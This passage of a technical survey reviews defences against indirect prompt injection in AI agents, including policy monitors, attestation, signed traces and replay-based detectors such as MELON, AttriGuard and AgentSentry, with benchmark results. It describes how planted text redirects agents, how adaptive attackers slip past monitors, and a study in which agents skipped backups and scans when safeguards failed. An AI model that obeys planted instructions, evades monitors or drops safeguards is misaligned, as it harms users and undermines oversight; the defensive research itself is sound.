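Other settings partly separate the two effects. With the first policy fixed for the whole run, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Refusing every expansion gave the lowest attack success rate of any fully automatic setting, and no attacks succeeded when people reviewed the first policy and every expansion. When Shi and colleagues had other models write the policies, the attack success rate stayed below 5%.

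Only 6% of updates needed approval. But AgentDojo has few tasks in which the agent discovers partway through that it needs another tool, so the share would probably be higher for work like the to-do email.

Other teams found a larger loss of utility. In the AgentArmor comparison, Progent completed 64% of tasks, compared with 73% for the undefended agent. Li and colleagues saw utility drop sharply on AgentDyn, which they attribute to the difficulty of writing accurate rules for many tools. Wang, Li and colleagues found that Progent did little against changed arguments.

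*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that an update based on hostile tool results may loosen those policies. The solver prevents this only if the approver recognises bad updates.

### Who writes the policy

Plan-first designs, AgentArmor, and Progent all put ordinary software between the agent and its tools. They differ in where that software gets its policy and in how much an attacker can affect it.

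| | Graph fixed beforehand (IPIGuard, CaMeL) | Graph rebuilt during the run (AgentArmor) | Rules for each call (Progent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the policy | A model plans from the user's request; people write CaMeL's tool policies | Developers set the types and rules; a model infers the links | People can write general rules; a model writes the task's rules |
| What untrusted content can influence | Arguments, added read-only calls and the choice of branch | The inferred links, and so the types that reach each call | Proposed updates to the rules |
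| What limits that influence | The plan allows no new calls that change anything | The rules stay fixed, but nothing independent checks the links | New permissions need approval |
| What happens with the to-do email | The agent can't take the actions it asks for | A setting allows or forbids following it | Someone must approve the extra tools |

AgentArmor's weakness is the hardest of these to notice, because a wrong link in its graph produces a call that looks properly authorised. A plan that is too narrow fails visibly, and an expansion in Progent produces a request that someone can inspect.

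### Separating a proposal from permission

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate powers uses them on behalf of someone who has none. On this view, a monitor can let outside text suggest an action as long as permission for it comes from somewhere else. Several designs from 2026 apply this idea after the agent proposes a call and before the call runs, a moment that *PROVISO* (2026) calls the commitment point.

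*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* develops the idea in the most detail, in a monitor called SARA. In its example, a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can't know the file's identifier until it searches, so it has to take the identifier from the search result. The same result might also contain a request to send a copy to someone else. The identifier supplies a missing detail of an action the user has already permitted, while adding the second recipient would go beyond that permission.

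SARA keeps three records:

- *A contract*, drawn from the user's request alone, lists the permitted effects, the people and objects they may involve, and any arguments the user stated.
- *A list of action origins* records what outside text has proposed. A separate model call reads each tool result without seeing the user's goal and looks for text that urges an action. It doesn't judge whether the text is hostile. An address in a contact list is ordinary data, but the same address in a request to forward a report goes on the list.
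- *A history* contains calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded, with their results.

Once the list has an entry, SARA reviews every later call that changes something outside the agent. The call has to pass three tests:

Auth(c) = G(c) ∧ C(c) ∧ A(c)

G checks whether the call falls within the contract, C checks whether earlier legitimate steps produced the objects the call depends on, and A checks whether each argument has acceptable support. Another rule stops an attacker's value from gaining support through repetition. If an address first appears in a planted request and later in an ordinary lookup, the second appearance doesn't count as support, and the address still needs support from the user's request.

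These are the results with GPT-4o-mini, with utility measured when there was no attack:

| Defence | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.46% | 15.79% | 65.01% | 16.07% |
| IPIGuard | 69.93% | 1.39% | 42.55% | 0.71% |
| CaMeL | 40.94% | 0.11% | 25.30% | 0.12% |
| SARA | 66.67% | 0.06% | 56.03% | 0.17% |

IPIGuard's figures are good evidence for Li and colleagues' criticism of AgentDojo. Its fixed graph reduced utility by 2.5 percentage points on AgentDojo but by 22.5 points on AgentDyn. SARA reduced utility by 5.8 points on AgentDojo and 9.0 points on AgentDyn.

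CaMeL's score on AgentDyn is less certain. *AutoDojo* notes that Li and colleagues recorded zero utility for CaMeL with every model, and that it needs extensive policies for each environment. The SARA team's version of AgentDyn also had 141 user tasks rather than 60.

On AgentDyn, removing SARA's list of action origins raised attack success from 0.17% to 3.02%. Removing the final test on arguments raised it from 0.17% to 2.73%, although utility improved by about three points. Removing the history didn't increase attack success, but utility under attack fell from 54.92% to 42.10% because SARA could no longer trace where legitimate file identifiers had come from.

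SARA still relies on language models for its judgements, and *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* doesn't present it as a formal guarantee. Full review starts only after the first model call finds text that urges an action, so if that call misses the text, later calls can go unreviewed. The threat model also excludes users who tell an agent to carry out whatever outside content says. On such requests, SARA's designers take a position close to that of An and colleagues.

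*ActGuard* (2026) differs mainly in how it responds to a suspicious action. It compares each proposed action with what would be plausible at that point in the task, instead of with a fixed plan. If the action doesn't fit, ActGuard looks for the outside text that caused it, masks that text if a second check confirms it is malicious, and has the agent choose again. Masking removes the planted text from the agent's context, whereas simply blocking the action would leave it there.

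### Less secure routes after a failure

An agent that plans as it goes will also look for another way when a step fails. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, studied what happens when the failed step was a safeguard, such as backing up a file before editing it or scanning a document before uploading it. They tested seven models on 12 kinds of task involving files, uploads and databases.

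Agents skipped the protection in 84 of 251 runs even when everything worked. When the researchers made the protective step fail, agents then dropped the protection in 41 of 249 runs. When failures were placed at random, agents dropped it in 9 of 247 runs, partly because fewer of those runs had a failure. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the task, so a test of only the final result would have counted them as successes.

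This isn't a takeover as defined here, because no planted text determines the action, although an attacker could cause the failure on purpose. It matters for monitors because the agent will also try to recover when a monitor blocks a call. Progent's default error message includes an instruction to try other tools or arguments. Ma and colleagues studied failing services, not refusals by a monitor, but their results suggest that an agent blocked by a check on one tool may switch to another.

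ARGUS, the system built by Ma and colleagues, requires a valid scan of a file's current contents before any upload, whichever tool performs it. It checks again immediately before the upload and rejects the scan result if the file has changed since the scan. Ma and colleagues saw no loss of protection in 576 runs with this check, compared with 97 losses in 288 runs without it. A check that covers every upload route should prevent all such losses, so this result mostly confirms that the check worked on the tools tested.

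Warning agents did not reliably stop them. In a separate experiment, agents still planned unprotected operations in 68 runs after a genuine notice that a check had failed. Blocking those operations prevented the harm but often left the work unfinished. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone, and 21 of 33 when ARGUS also gave it guidance on how to continue safely.

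## Can attestation show that an agent has been taken over?

The monitors described so far run on the operator's own computers, so a customer or partner company has to take the operator's word that a monitor was on and that nobody had altered it. Remote attestation provides signed evidence of this that an outsider can check.

The usual form of attestation shows which software a machine has loaded. It can't reveal an indirect prompt injection, because the injection doesn't change the software. Other forms record what the software did while it ran. They can reveal some takeovers, but only if whoever checks the evidence knows what the agent should have done.

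### How remote attestation works

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, defines three roles. An attester, which older papers call the prover, produces evidence about its own state. A verifier compares that evidence with a policy. A relying party, such as a bank's server deciding whether to deal with another machine, acts on the verifier's result.

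Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, explains how this works with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores measurements and signing keys out of reach of ordinary software:

1. As the machine starts, it takes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each component it loads and adds it to a register in the TPM. The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded.
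2. The verifier sends a nonce, a number it has never used before.
3. The TPM signs the register values and the nonce with its own key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the register values with those expected for the software the operator claims to run.

The nonce prevents the operator from reusing a report from when the machine was in a good state. Sokolov tested the protocol on an emulated TPM. The verifier accepted a fresh report from the expected state, rejected one in which the model's measurement had changed, and rejected an old report sent in answer to a new nonce. Because the TPM was emulated, this shows that the protocol works but not that any real hardware is secure.

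Some processors can run code in an enclave, an isolated area that even the operating system can't read or modify, and sign a measurement of that code. A matching measurement identifies the code, but *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that it shows the code is known to be good only if someone has audited the source and can rebuild exactly the same program from it.

### From the loaded program to the path it takes

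Attackers could get around attestation based on code hashes long before AI agents existed. Return-oriented programming, for example, reuses a program's own code, so the code's hash still matches the expected value while the attacker controls the program.

Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, proposed attesting the path that a program takes as well as its code. Their system is for small devices with a single purpose. Before the device runs, the verifier works out the program's control-flow graph, calculates a measurement for every valid path and stores the results. While the program runs, a measurement engine in a protected part of the processor updates a hash at every branch:

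Hᵢ = H(Hₚᵣₑᵥ, Nᵢ)

Nᵢ identifies the block of code that the program is leaving, and Hₚᵣₑᵥ is the hash up to that point, which starts at zero. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so two different paths give different final hashes. When the run ends, the engine signs the result:

r = Sig_K(Auth, c)

Auth is the final hash plus some information about loops, c is the verifier's challenge, which contains a nonce, and K is a key that only the engine holds. The verifier checks the signature and looks for the measurement in its stored list. If the measurement isn't there, the program took a path it should never take.

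C-FLAT can also reveal some attacks that stay inside the graph. In an example from Abera and colleagues, a program runs a privileged routine for authenticated users and an ordinary routine for everyone else. An attacker who changes the stored result of the authentication check can make the program run the privileged routine. CFI allows this because both routines are in the graph. With C-FLAT, the two paths have different hashes, so the verifier can detect that the privileged routine ran, but identifying this as an attack also requires knowing that the user was not authorized.

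### Loops in C-FLAT

If every pass through a loop went into the main hash, loops would quickly make the list of valid measurements unmanageable. Running a loop three times would give a different hash from running it four times, and the verifier would need an entry for each.

C-FLAT treats a loop as a small separate program. It starts a new hash for each pass and counts how often each distinct path through the loop occurs. When the loop ends, the main hash continues from its value just before the loop began. The signed report then contains the main hash and a list of pairs,

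⟨Hᵢ, #Hᵢ⟩

where #Hᵢ is the number of times the program took the path with hash Hᵢ. The main hash is the same however often the loop runs, and the verifier can still see the count.

C-FLAT also matches each function's return to the call that started it, so it can reveal the mismatched returns that control-flow bending relies on.

### The syringe pump tests

Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on a Raspberry Pi 2 running the control software for a syringe pump, which dispenses measured amounts of fluid. The program had 13,000 instructions, 332 transfers in its control-flow graph and 20 loops. The longest report was 1,527 bytes. They wrote three attacks, and C-FLAT's reports contained evidence of each:

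- *Moving the pump without a request.* This attack chained together existing pieces of code. The resulting hash was not on the verifier's list.
- *Changing the stored dose.* The program followed a valid path, but the loop count revealed how much fluid it had dispensed.
- *Changing the table that translates keypad signals.* The program registered a key press that never happened. The loop count revealed which key it had registered.

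A verifier that has only the list of valid paths can detect only the first attack. To detect the other two, it also needs to know what dose somebody requested or that nobody pressed the key. For a syringe pump, that information is simple and may well be available. The equivalent for an agent is knowing which actions and arguments the user wanted.

Attestation added 1.2 seconds to dispensing 0.5 ml and 4.8 seconds to dispensing 2 ml, which is negligible for a pump that delivers those amounts over an hour. Abera and colleagues excluded data-only attacks that don't affect any branch, such as making a program send a private key over the network in place of other data. During such an attack, the program's path and loop counts would be as expected.

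### Too many valid paths

Even when loops are handled separately, the number of valid paths grows very fast. A program with 20 independent two-way branches has just over a million (2²⁰) paths. Abera and colleagues acknowledged that this could make verification cumbersome for complex programs. Their prototype found its valid measurements by running the program on a set of inputs, which is reasonable for a syringe pump.

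In *ReCFA*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) judged that measuring every path in advance was unrealistic for large programs. Their system sends the verifier a condensed record of the program's calls, returns and indirect jumps. It leaves out calls that the verifier can infer from others, keeps one copy of each repeated path through a loop, and compresses the rest. The verifier reconstructs the events and checks them against the control-flow graph, using its own shadow stack to match calls with returns.

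This removes the need for a list of complete paths, but ReCFA can't show everything C-FLAT could. It is essentially CFI checked remotely, and Zhang and colleagues exclude data attacks that stay within the graph. ReCFA also keeps only one copy of a repeated path, which discards the loop count that showed the syringe pump's dose had been altered.

Most recent schemes send the full log, according to *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026), because a verifier can't recover a long path from a single hash. Some designs also pause the program while they send the log and let it continue only after the verifier accepts the evidence, so attestation can stop an attack as well as document it.

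Applying C-FLAT directly to the software around a language model would reveal little about a takeover, because that software runs much the same steps whether the model is reading an ordinary email or a malicious one. The sequence of tool calls is more informative and would be easy to hash. But the verifier would need a list of the valid sequences for the user's request, and no such list exists for an agent that plans as it goes.

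### Attesting an agent's model, tools and prompt

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested what attesting an agent's configuration can and can't detect. ATI is for agents that work with agents at other organisations. It checks who sent a request and whether a recognised authority issued the sender's certificate. Then, before the model runs, its attestation step compares the agent's model, one of its tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved versions.

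They ran each attack with five models, five wordings and three repetitions, 75 trials in all. A panel of five language models judged whether each attack had been stopped. These are the rates just before and just after they switched on the attestation step:

| Attack | What changes | Stopped without attestation | Stopped with attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped model | The model that runs | 0% | 100% |
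| Altered tool | The web-search tool | 81% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | The agent's standing instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Prompt injection | A note that the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

Without attestation, attacks were stopped mainly because models refused to carry them out. Such refusals can't help against a swapped model, because the replacement does the job it receives. Refusals also varied widely between models, with two of the five stopping none of the prompt injections and another stopping 93%. All five models are small or older, so the 52% average is weak evidence about current ones. More importantly, attestation did not change that average.

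The attacks in the last two rows are similar, but only the first changes a text with an approved hash. Somebody added a hidden instruction to the agent's system prompt in the first attack, while in the second the instruction was in a student's advising notes. Nobody could calculate an approved hash for the notes in advance, because the agent's job is to read notes that people haven't written yet.

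The 100% rates are expected from an exact comparison with an approved value. For the altered prompt, Nguyen and Husain ran only the undefended test and the test with attestation, and inferred the intermediate figure from how the checks work. The tests also didn't involve remote attestation in the full sense. The checks ran in the same process as the agent, once per request, and produced no signed report. Their released software does use signed reports, but these come from the computer that hosts the calling agent, and a compromised host could send false ones.

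### Attesting the monitor

Attestation may be more useful for the software that checks an agent than for the agent itself. The reference monitors in earlier sections depend on nobody altering them, and attestation can give an outsider evidence that nobody has.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to guardrails, programs that screen an agent's responses or tool calls. The guardrail runs in an enclave, which signs a measurement of the guardrail's code together with a hash of the user's message and the agent's response. A user can then confirm that a particular public guardrail ran on that response, while the developer keeps the agent's instructions private. In simulated attacks, verification failed every time the attacker changed the guardrail, the signed document or the response.

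A response can have a valid proof and still be harmful, because the guardrail may have approved it by mistake. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails that Jin and colleagues used, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. The researchers warn developers not to advertise the system as a proof of safety.

Signing each tool call has a similar limit. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes AttestMCP, which gives every call a cryptographic code that covers the session, tool and arguments. This lets the receiving software detect a forged or altered call. But a call caused by an injection goes through the same legitimate software as any other, so it also gets a valid code. AttestMCP limits such calls through a separate table of permissions.

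### AEGIS and the attestation of behaviour

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) propose attesting an agent's behaviour against limits derived from its task. Their system, AEGIS, is for agents on shared supercomputers. These agents run with their users' full permissions, which may cover several unrelated projects. If planted text takes over an agent, login checks and file permissions don't help, because the agent has legitimate access to everything it uses.

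Each agent starts with a constraint profile, which covers five areas:

- the files it may read or write, and how much data
- the network addresses it may contact, and how much it may send
- the tools it may run
- the time, memory and machines it may use
- the projects and other agents it may exchange data with

A person can write the profile, choose a template, or have a language model infer it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to one job on the cluster, so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.

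AEGIS then monitors the agent from outside. A program must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel, whenever it opens a file, contacts a server or starts another program. AEGIS records six kinds of system call using eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel. The record doesn't depend on what the agent reports about itself.

AEGIS sends a signed bundle of evidence to a central verifier, by default once a second. The bundle contains the agent's recent accesses, its data totals and a hash of its process state. The verifier compares this evidence with the profile and also checks for patterns across agents. For example, if one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards, the verifier can flag a possible hidden channel between them.

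Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, remove its access to shared files, suspend its job, or end the job and cancel its credentials.

AEGIS checks whether each action falls within the profile, regardless of order, instead of using a list of valid paths as C-FLAT does. This suits an agent that plans as it goes, but like a coarse control-flow graph, it allows many sequences that the task doesn't need.

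### What AEGIS detected

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four kinds of attack, three times each, on a machine typical of current supercomputers. AEGIS detected the attack in all 12 runs.

| Attack | How the attacker gets in | What gave it away | Median data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through shared files | Planted text in project data | A forbidden file and an unapproved address | 68 bytes |
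| Through a shared machine | Planted text in temporary storage | A forbidden network connection | 50 bytes |
| Through a tool | Hidden instructions in a tool's output | Access to a sensitive file and data leaving the system | 519 bytes |
| Through several agents | Hijacked agents that pass data to one another | A forbidden file and a hidden channel | 503 bytes |

The median time to detection was about 500 milliseconds for all four. This mostly reflects the set-up, because the researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second interval. Detection took about 50 milliseconds with a 100-millisecond interval and five seconds with a ten-second interval. In every case, some data left before AEGIS responded. A few hundred bytes is a small loss from a scientific dataset, but it is more than enough to contain a password, so Li and colleagues suggest that some resources may need a check before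 access.

A separate simulation tested AEGIS with parts switched off. AEGIS missed one of the four attacks when it lacked any one of these checks: volume limits, rules on sensitive files, comparison between agents, or a list of known injection phrases. A version that checked only file paths missed all four. Detecting each attack therefore depended on a single specialised check, so the results give little idea of how AEGIS would do against an attack that none of those checks covers. The list of injection phrases, which caught the attack through a tool, is off by default.

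AEGIS raised no false alarms in six legitimate workflows totaling 42 actions. This is encouraging but weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. Even if each legitimate action had a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, independently of the others, a test of 42 actions would show no false alarms about one time in nine.

### Harmful actions that fit the profile

Li and colleagues write that hijacked agents "inevitably produce" violations of their behavioural limits. This claim seems too strong. It holds for an agent that opens another project's files or contacts an unknown server, but the misdirected payments and emails in earlier sections use the same tools and services that the task requires.

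The agent that summarises a web page and emails the summary to the boss needs a profile that lets it read the page and contact the mail server. If planted text changes the recipient, the agent may still open the same files, contact the same server and send about the same amount of data. AEGIS records connections and data totals, but it can't read a recipient's address inside an encrypted connection. A slanted summary would be equally hard to detect.

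The connection to the model raises the same difficulty. An agent that uses a commercial model must constantly send it text over an encrypted connection. AEGIS can limit how much the agent sends and which files it reads beforehand, but it can't determine which parts of the permitted data belong in a particular message.

Li and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile, and that an action that falls in a gap in the profile does not count as a violation. They recommend human review of profiles for systems that need high assurance. A tighter profile would catch more, but some harmful actions differ from intended ones only in why the agent took them. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes this as a general limit of checking execution traces, since a path can remain permissible even when untrusted content, rather than the user's goal, led the agent to choose it.

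AEGIS also relies on the kernel, the monitoring software on each machine and the job scheduler. An attacker who controlled the kernel could falsify the evidence before AEGIS signed it.

### What a signed trace adds

A trace is a step-by-step record of what an agent did. Several of the monitors described earlier build one to decide whether to allow the next call. Signing the trace makes it useful to people who didn't see the agent run and don't trust whoever kept the record.

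Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, describe a detailed version. A contract sets out what the agent may do and for how long. The model proposes actions, a gateway allows or refuses them, a separate component carries them out, and a recorder signs an entry for each event. Every entry eᵢ also contains the hash of the one before it:

prevᵢ = H(eᵢ₋₁)

If someone later changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. A validator can check that the contract was in force, that the gateway approved every action that had an effect, that nothing happened after a refusal, and that the chain is intact. It also checks that the recorded inputs and software versions match those needed to repeat the run.

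After a suspected takeover, an investigator can use such a trace to find the page the agent read, the call that followed and the rule that allowed it. An attacker who controls the agent can't remove that evidence without being detected. Rhodes and Kang altered traces and bypassed the gateway in 10,000 trials of each type, and the validator rejected every resulting trace. They note that this result follows from the design, and they didn't test an attacker who could forge signatures.

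A trace that nobody has altered may still be incomplete. The validator can't detect an action that nobody recorded, so Rhodes and Kang give only one component the credentials to change anything, and require it to get the recorder's acknowledgement before it acts. If those credentials leak, an attacker can act without leaving an entry in the trace. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, found no agreed way to measure how complete an agent's trace is, since the missing part was never recorded.

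Nguyen and Husain found a related gap in ATI's signed log. Their check detects changed entries and entries missing from the middle, but not entries missing from the end, because nothing records how long the log should be. Anyone who obtains the signing key could also write a different history that passes the check.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, apply signed traces to software development. Their design stores the logs of every agent session that contributed to a code change and signs a statement linking those logs to the change. A gate can then refuse to release code that has no valid statement. They describe the components but don't report any tests. They note that the signature shows that a particular signer produced the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is complete or true.

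### What a valid trace leaves undecided

Even an accurate and complete trace has to be compared with a standard. Rhodes and Kang use the contract, and they acknowledge that harmful actions will produce valid traces if the contract permits them. Their system doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits what an agent can do afterwards to what the contract allows.

Adding evidence about the machine doesn't reliably show whether an agent has been taken over. Sokolov combines a signed record of an agent's actions with a TPM report, so that a reviewer can check both whether each action was authorised and whether the expected software produced the record. An injected action can pass both checks if it uses authority the agent already has. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, similarly concludes that neither enclaves nor audit trails can verify that an agent's intent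 was legitimate.

Suppose the user asks the agent to email its summary to the contact person listed on the web page, and the contract allows one email to an address found there. If an attacker has planted a false address, the trace will contain the page, the address, the gateway's approval and the email, all correctly signed and in the right order. Someone who knows the real contact can find the mistake in the trace, but the validator can only check the trace against the contract.

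## Can a takeover be detected by replaying the agent or reading its activations?

A signed trace can show that an agent read a web page and then sent an email, but not whether the page caused the email. Some researchers test this directly by rerunning the agent with a changed input to see whether it still makes the same tool call, or by examining the numbers inside the model as it works. Neither approach needs a list of permitted steps, because both are meant to detect the takeover itself.

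### MELON's masked run

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the idea that a hijacked agent depends less on its user. Once planted text has redirected the agent, its next action would be much the same whatever the user had asked for:

P(A | T, H, O′) ≈ P(A | O′)

Here A is the next action, T is the user's task, H is the agent's earlier actions, and O′ is the tool results, including the planted text. In a normal run, removing the user's task makes the same action far less likely.

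MELON runs the model twice at each step. The original run is the agent's ordinary work. The masked run keeps the same tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral one to summarise them and follow any instructions in them. If the original run proposes a tool call that closely resembles one from the masked run, MELON stops the agent before the call takes effect.

In the email example, a clean web page contains no instruction to write to the boss, so the model produces no such email in the masked run. If the page contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, the model will probably propose forwarding it in the masked run. If the model also proposes this in the original run, the agent has been hijacked.

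To compare two calls, MELON turns each into a short description and then into a vector, and measures the angle between the vectors. It raises an alarm when

sim(c, h) > 0.8

for any call c in the original run and any call h that the masked run has made so far. MELON keeps the earlier masked calls because a hijacked agent may finish part of the user's task before it turns to the attacker's. For emails it compares only the recipients, and for payments only the recipient and the amount, so a reworded message doesn't hide a match.

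A simpler rule would raise an alarm whenever the masked run makes any call. Zhu and colleagues rejected it because many planted instructions fail to redirect the agent, and stopping those runs would interrupt legitimate work.

### MELON's results

The team tested MELON on AgentDojo's 629 attack cases with four styles of attack. These are the averages without and with MELON:

| Model | Attack success | Utility under attack | Utility without attack |
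|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.06% to 0.24% | 69.08% to 58.78% | 80.41% to 68.04% |
| o3-mini | 15.78% to 0.95% | 46.50% to 36.29% | 57.73% to 50.52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.50% to 1.27% | 54.65% to 46.30% | 74.88% to 63.92% |

MELON stops the whole run when it raises an alarm, so the user's task fails along with the attack. With GPT-4o, repeating the user's request after each tool result recovered much of the lost utility, raising it to 76.29% without an attack and 68.72% under attack. The masked run roughly doubles the cost of using a commercial model, although it can execute in parallel with the original.

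Comparing only tool calls mattered most. When Zhu and colleagues compared the model's whole responses, including its written text, 17.33% of the most effective attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, up from 0.95% when they compared only tool calls. Changing the similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference.

In 48 of 66 attacks that MELON missed, the attacker only wanted the agent to write something, such as a recommendation for an expensive purchase. MELON doesn't check written text, and these cases are not takeovers as this report defines them. In most of the other 18, the two runs made different tool calls because the original run already had information that the masked run looked up again, or because the model invented a fact or a tool.

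The paper's title calls MELON a "provable" defence. The proof concerns a larger version that averages the similarity scores from n masked runs, each with a different neutral request. If the average score for harmless actions is μ and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of a false alarm is at most

exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

With 100 masked runs, μ = 0.3 and θ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.03%, slightly above the paper's own figure. But the inequality behind it assumes that the runs err independently. All 100 use the same model and read the same text, so an attack that escapes detection in one is likely to escape it in others. The bound also requires μ to be below θ. If a legitimate task depends on outside content, its score may be above the threshold, and in that case more runs make a false alarm more likely.

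### AttriGuard's weakened tool results

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, keep the user's request and weaken the tool results instead. They want to know how much a proposed call c owes to the steering power of the outside text, which they define as

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

where p is the probability of the call given the full tool results, and p₀ is its probability if those results could supply facts but not steer the agent. Commercial models generally don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks whether the call survives a second run:

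1. The agent proposes a call after reading the full tool results.
2. A helper model rewrites the results. It turns computer-readable records into plain sentences and turns commands into reports of what the text contains, while keeping names, numbers and other facts.
3. The agent's model chooses again, with the same request and the same earlier actions but the rewritten results.
4. AttriGuard blocks the call if the second run doesn't use that tool, and allows it if the second run makes the same call. If only the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the proposed call still fits the user's task.

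When AttriGuard blocks a call, the agent gets an empty result with a warning and continues. The second run reuses the agent's earlier actions because two independent runs would diverge even without an attack, and each difference could be mistaken for one.

In the paper's example, a web page contains a request to send a message. The agent proposes the messaging call in the first run but not in the second, so AttriGuard blocks it. When the page is clean, the agent proposes saving its content to a notepad in both runs, so AttriGuard allows that call.

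The agent still works from the full results. In a test where it acted on the rewritten results instead, no attacks succeeded, but GPT-4.1-mini's utility fell from 70.59% to 61.76%, because rewriting can lose details that a tool call needs.

### AttriGuard's results

AttriGuard stopped every attack in the main AgentDojo test, which covered four models and four styles of attack. These are the detailed results for two of the models:

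| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no defence | With AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | With AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 16.89% | 0% | 15.48% | 0% |
| Utility under attack | 42.72% | 52.32% | 47.70% | 48.02% |
| Utility without attack | 57.61% | 67.39% | 59.78% | 54.35% |
| Seconds per task | 11.5 | 32.4 | 14.2 | 41.2 |

With Llama, the agent also used about twice as many tokens, not counting the helper model's. Its utility on AgentDojo's travel tasks fell by roughly 20 percentage points. These tasks can take up to 18 tool calls, and every legitimate call has to pass a separate test.

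The zero success rate covers 882 attack cases, after He and colleagues removed 62 others in which the attacker wanted the agent only to produce text or the user had left the decision to outside content. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, average attack success with AttriGuard ranged from 17% to 52% depending on the model. They attribute these rates to the benchmark's scoring, which counts any use of certain tools as a successful attack even when the user asked for it.

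A further adaptive test on 61 cases used a stricter setting that removes claims that one step requires another. The automated attacker had details of how the defence worked, feedback on which calls it blocked, and 200 attempts per case. It succeeded in four cases with Gemini and six with Llama. The same kind of attacker succeeded against MELON in 50 of the 61 cases with Gemini.

All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. An agent may reasonably visit a site to find out more, so the attacker could drop the commanding language and just mention that more information was available there. The agent then made the same call in the second run because it looked like a sensible step in the user's task.

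### AgentSentry's four replays

*AgentSentry* varies both the request and the tool result. Each time a tool returns something, the system can replay the agent's next choice under four conditions, without carrying out any of the resulting calls:

| Replay | Request | Tool result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The user's | Original | What the agent is about to do |
| Ordinary, cleaned | The user's | Without planted instructions | Whether the agent would still do it |
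| Probe | A fixed question | Original | Whether the result contains instructions, and what they ask for |
| Probe, cleaned | A fixed question | Without planted instructions | Whether the requested action disappears |

To answer the fixed question, the model judges whether any passages in the tool result are meant to control the agent and, if so, which ones. Ordinary software then cuts only those passages.

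Let a be the action the agent is about to take and m the action that the planted instructions ask for. AgentSentry calculates two scores from how often each action appears in the replays:

S_L = p_ordinary(a) − p_ordinary,cleaned(a)

S_M = p_probe(m) − p_probe,cleaned(m)

The tests used one replay per condition, so each p is either 0 or 1. The main rule raises an alarm when both scores are positive, meaning that the agent's action depends on the planted passages even when the user's request is present, and that those passages contain an instruction.

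Two more rules cover slower attacks. One raises an alarm if the agent's actions depend less and less on the user, or if S_M rises, over the last three tool results. The other checks for a consequential action that exactly matches one that planted text requested a few steps earlier.

After an alarm, AgentSentry removes the passages from the agent's context and has the agent choose an action again. It then checks the new action against the user's request and a policy, so this repair stage needs some rules written in advance.

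### A calendar entry and a hotel review

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to arrange a lunch, and a calendar entry contains text planted to gain access to the user's email. The probe detects the planted instructions in the first tool result. AgentSentry raises no alarm then, because the agent proposes only to look up a contact and then create the lunch event, and it still proposes both actions after the result is cleaned. At the third result, the agent proposes to read the unread email. It doesn't propose this once the planted text is removed, so the main rule raises an alarm. The agent then arranges the lunch without reading any email.

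In the second example, an agent compares hotels in Paris and London. Text planted in the reviews is meant to make it recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. Without a defense, the agent compares the hotels correctly but adds the recommendation. With AgentSentry, it gives the correct total of $720 and omits the recommendation. MELON and AttriGuard don't cover this kind of harm, since it involves no tool call.

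However, the alarm in the hotel case came when the agent was about to look up the London reviews, which its user wanted. The main rule did not trigger because the agent still chose that call after the content was cleaned. The trend rule triggered because planted instructions had appeared after earlier results without any. AgentSentry was therefore detecting planted instructions, with no sign yet that the agent would obey them.

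### AgentSentry's results and a comparison of the three

AgentSentry's designers tested it on a newer version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases. They also ran MELON and AttriGuard, counting a false alarm whenever a defence intervened in a task without an attack:

| Model and defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defence | 26.17% | 50.40% | 0% |
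| GPT-4o, MELON | 0.95% | 30.25% | 23.71% |
| GPT-4o, AttriGuard | 4.15% | 72.29% | 25.77% |
| GPT-4o, AgentSentry | 0% | 74.13% | 2.06% |
| Qwen3-Max, no defence | 33.22% | 57.73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Max, MELON | 1.67% | 41.10% | 14.43% |
| Qwen3-Max, AttriGuard | 7.26% | 74.89% | 23.71% |
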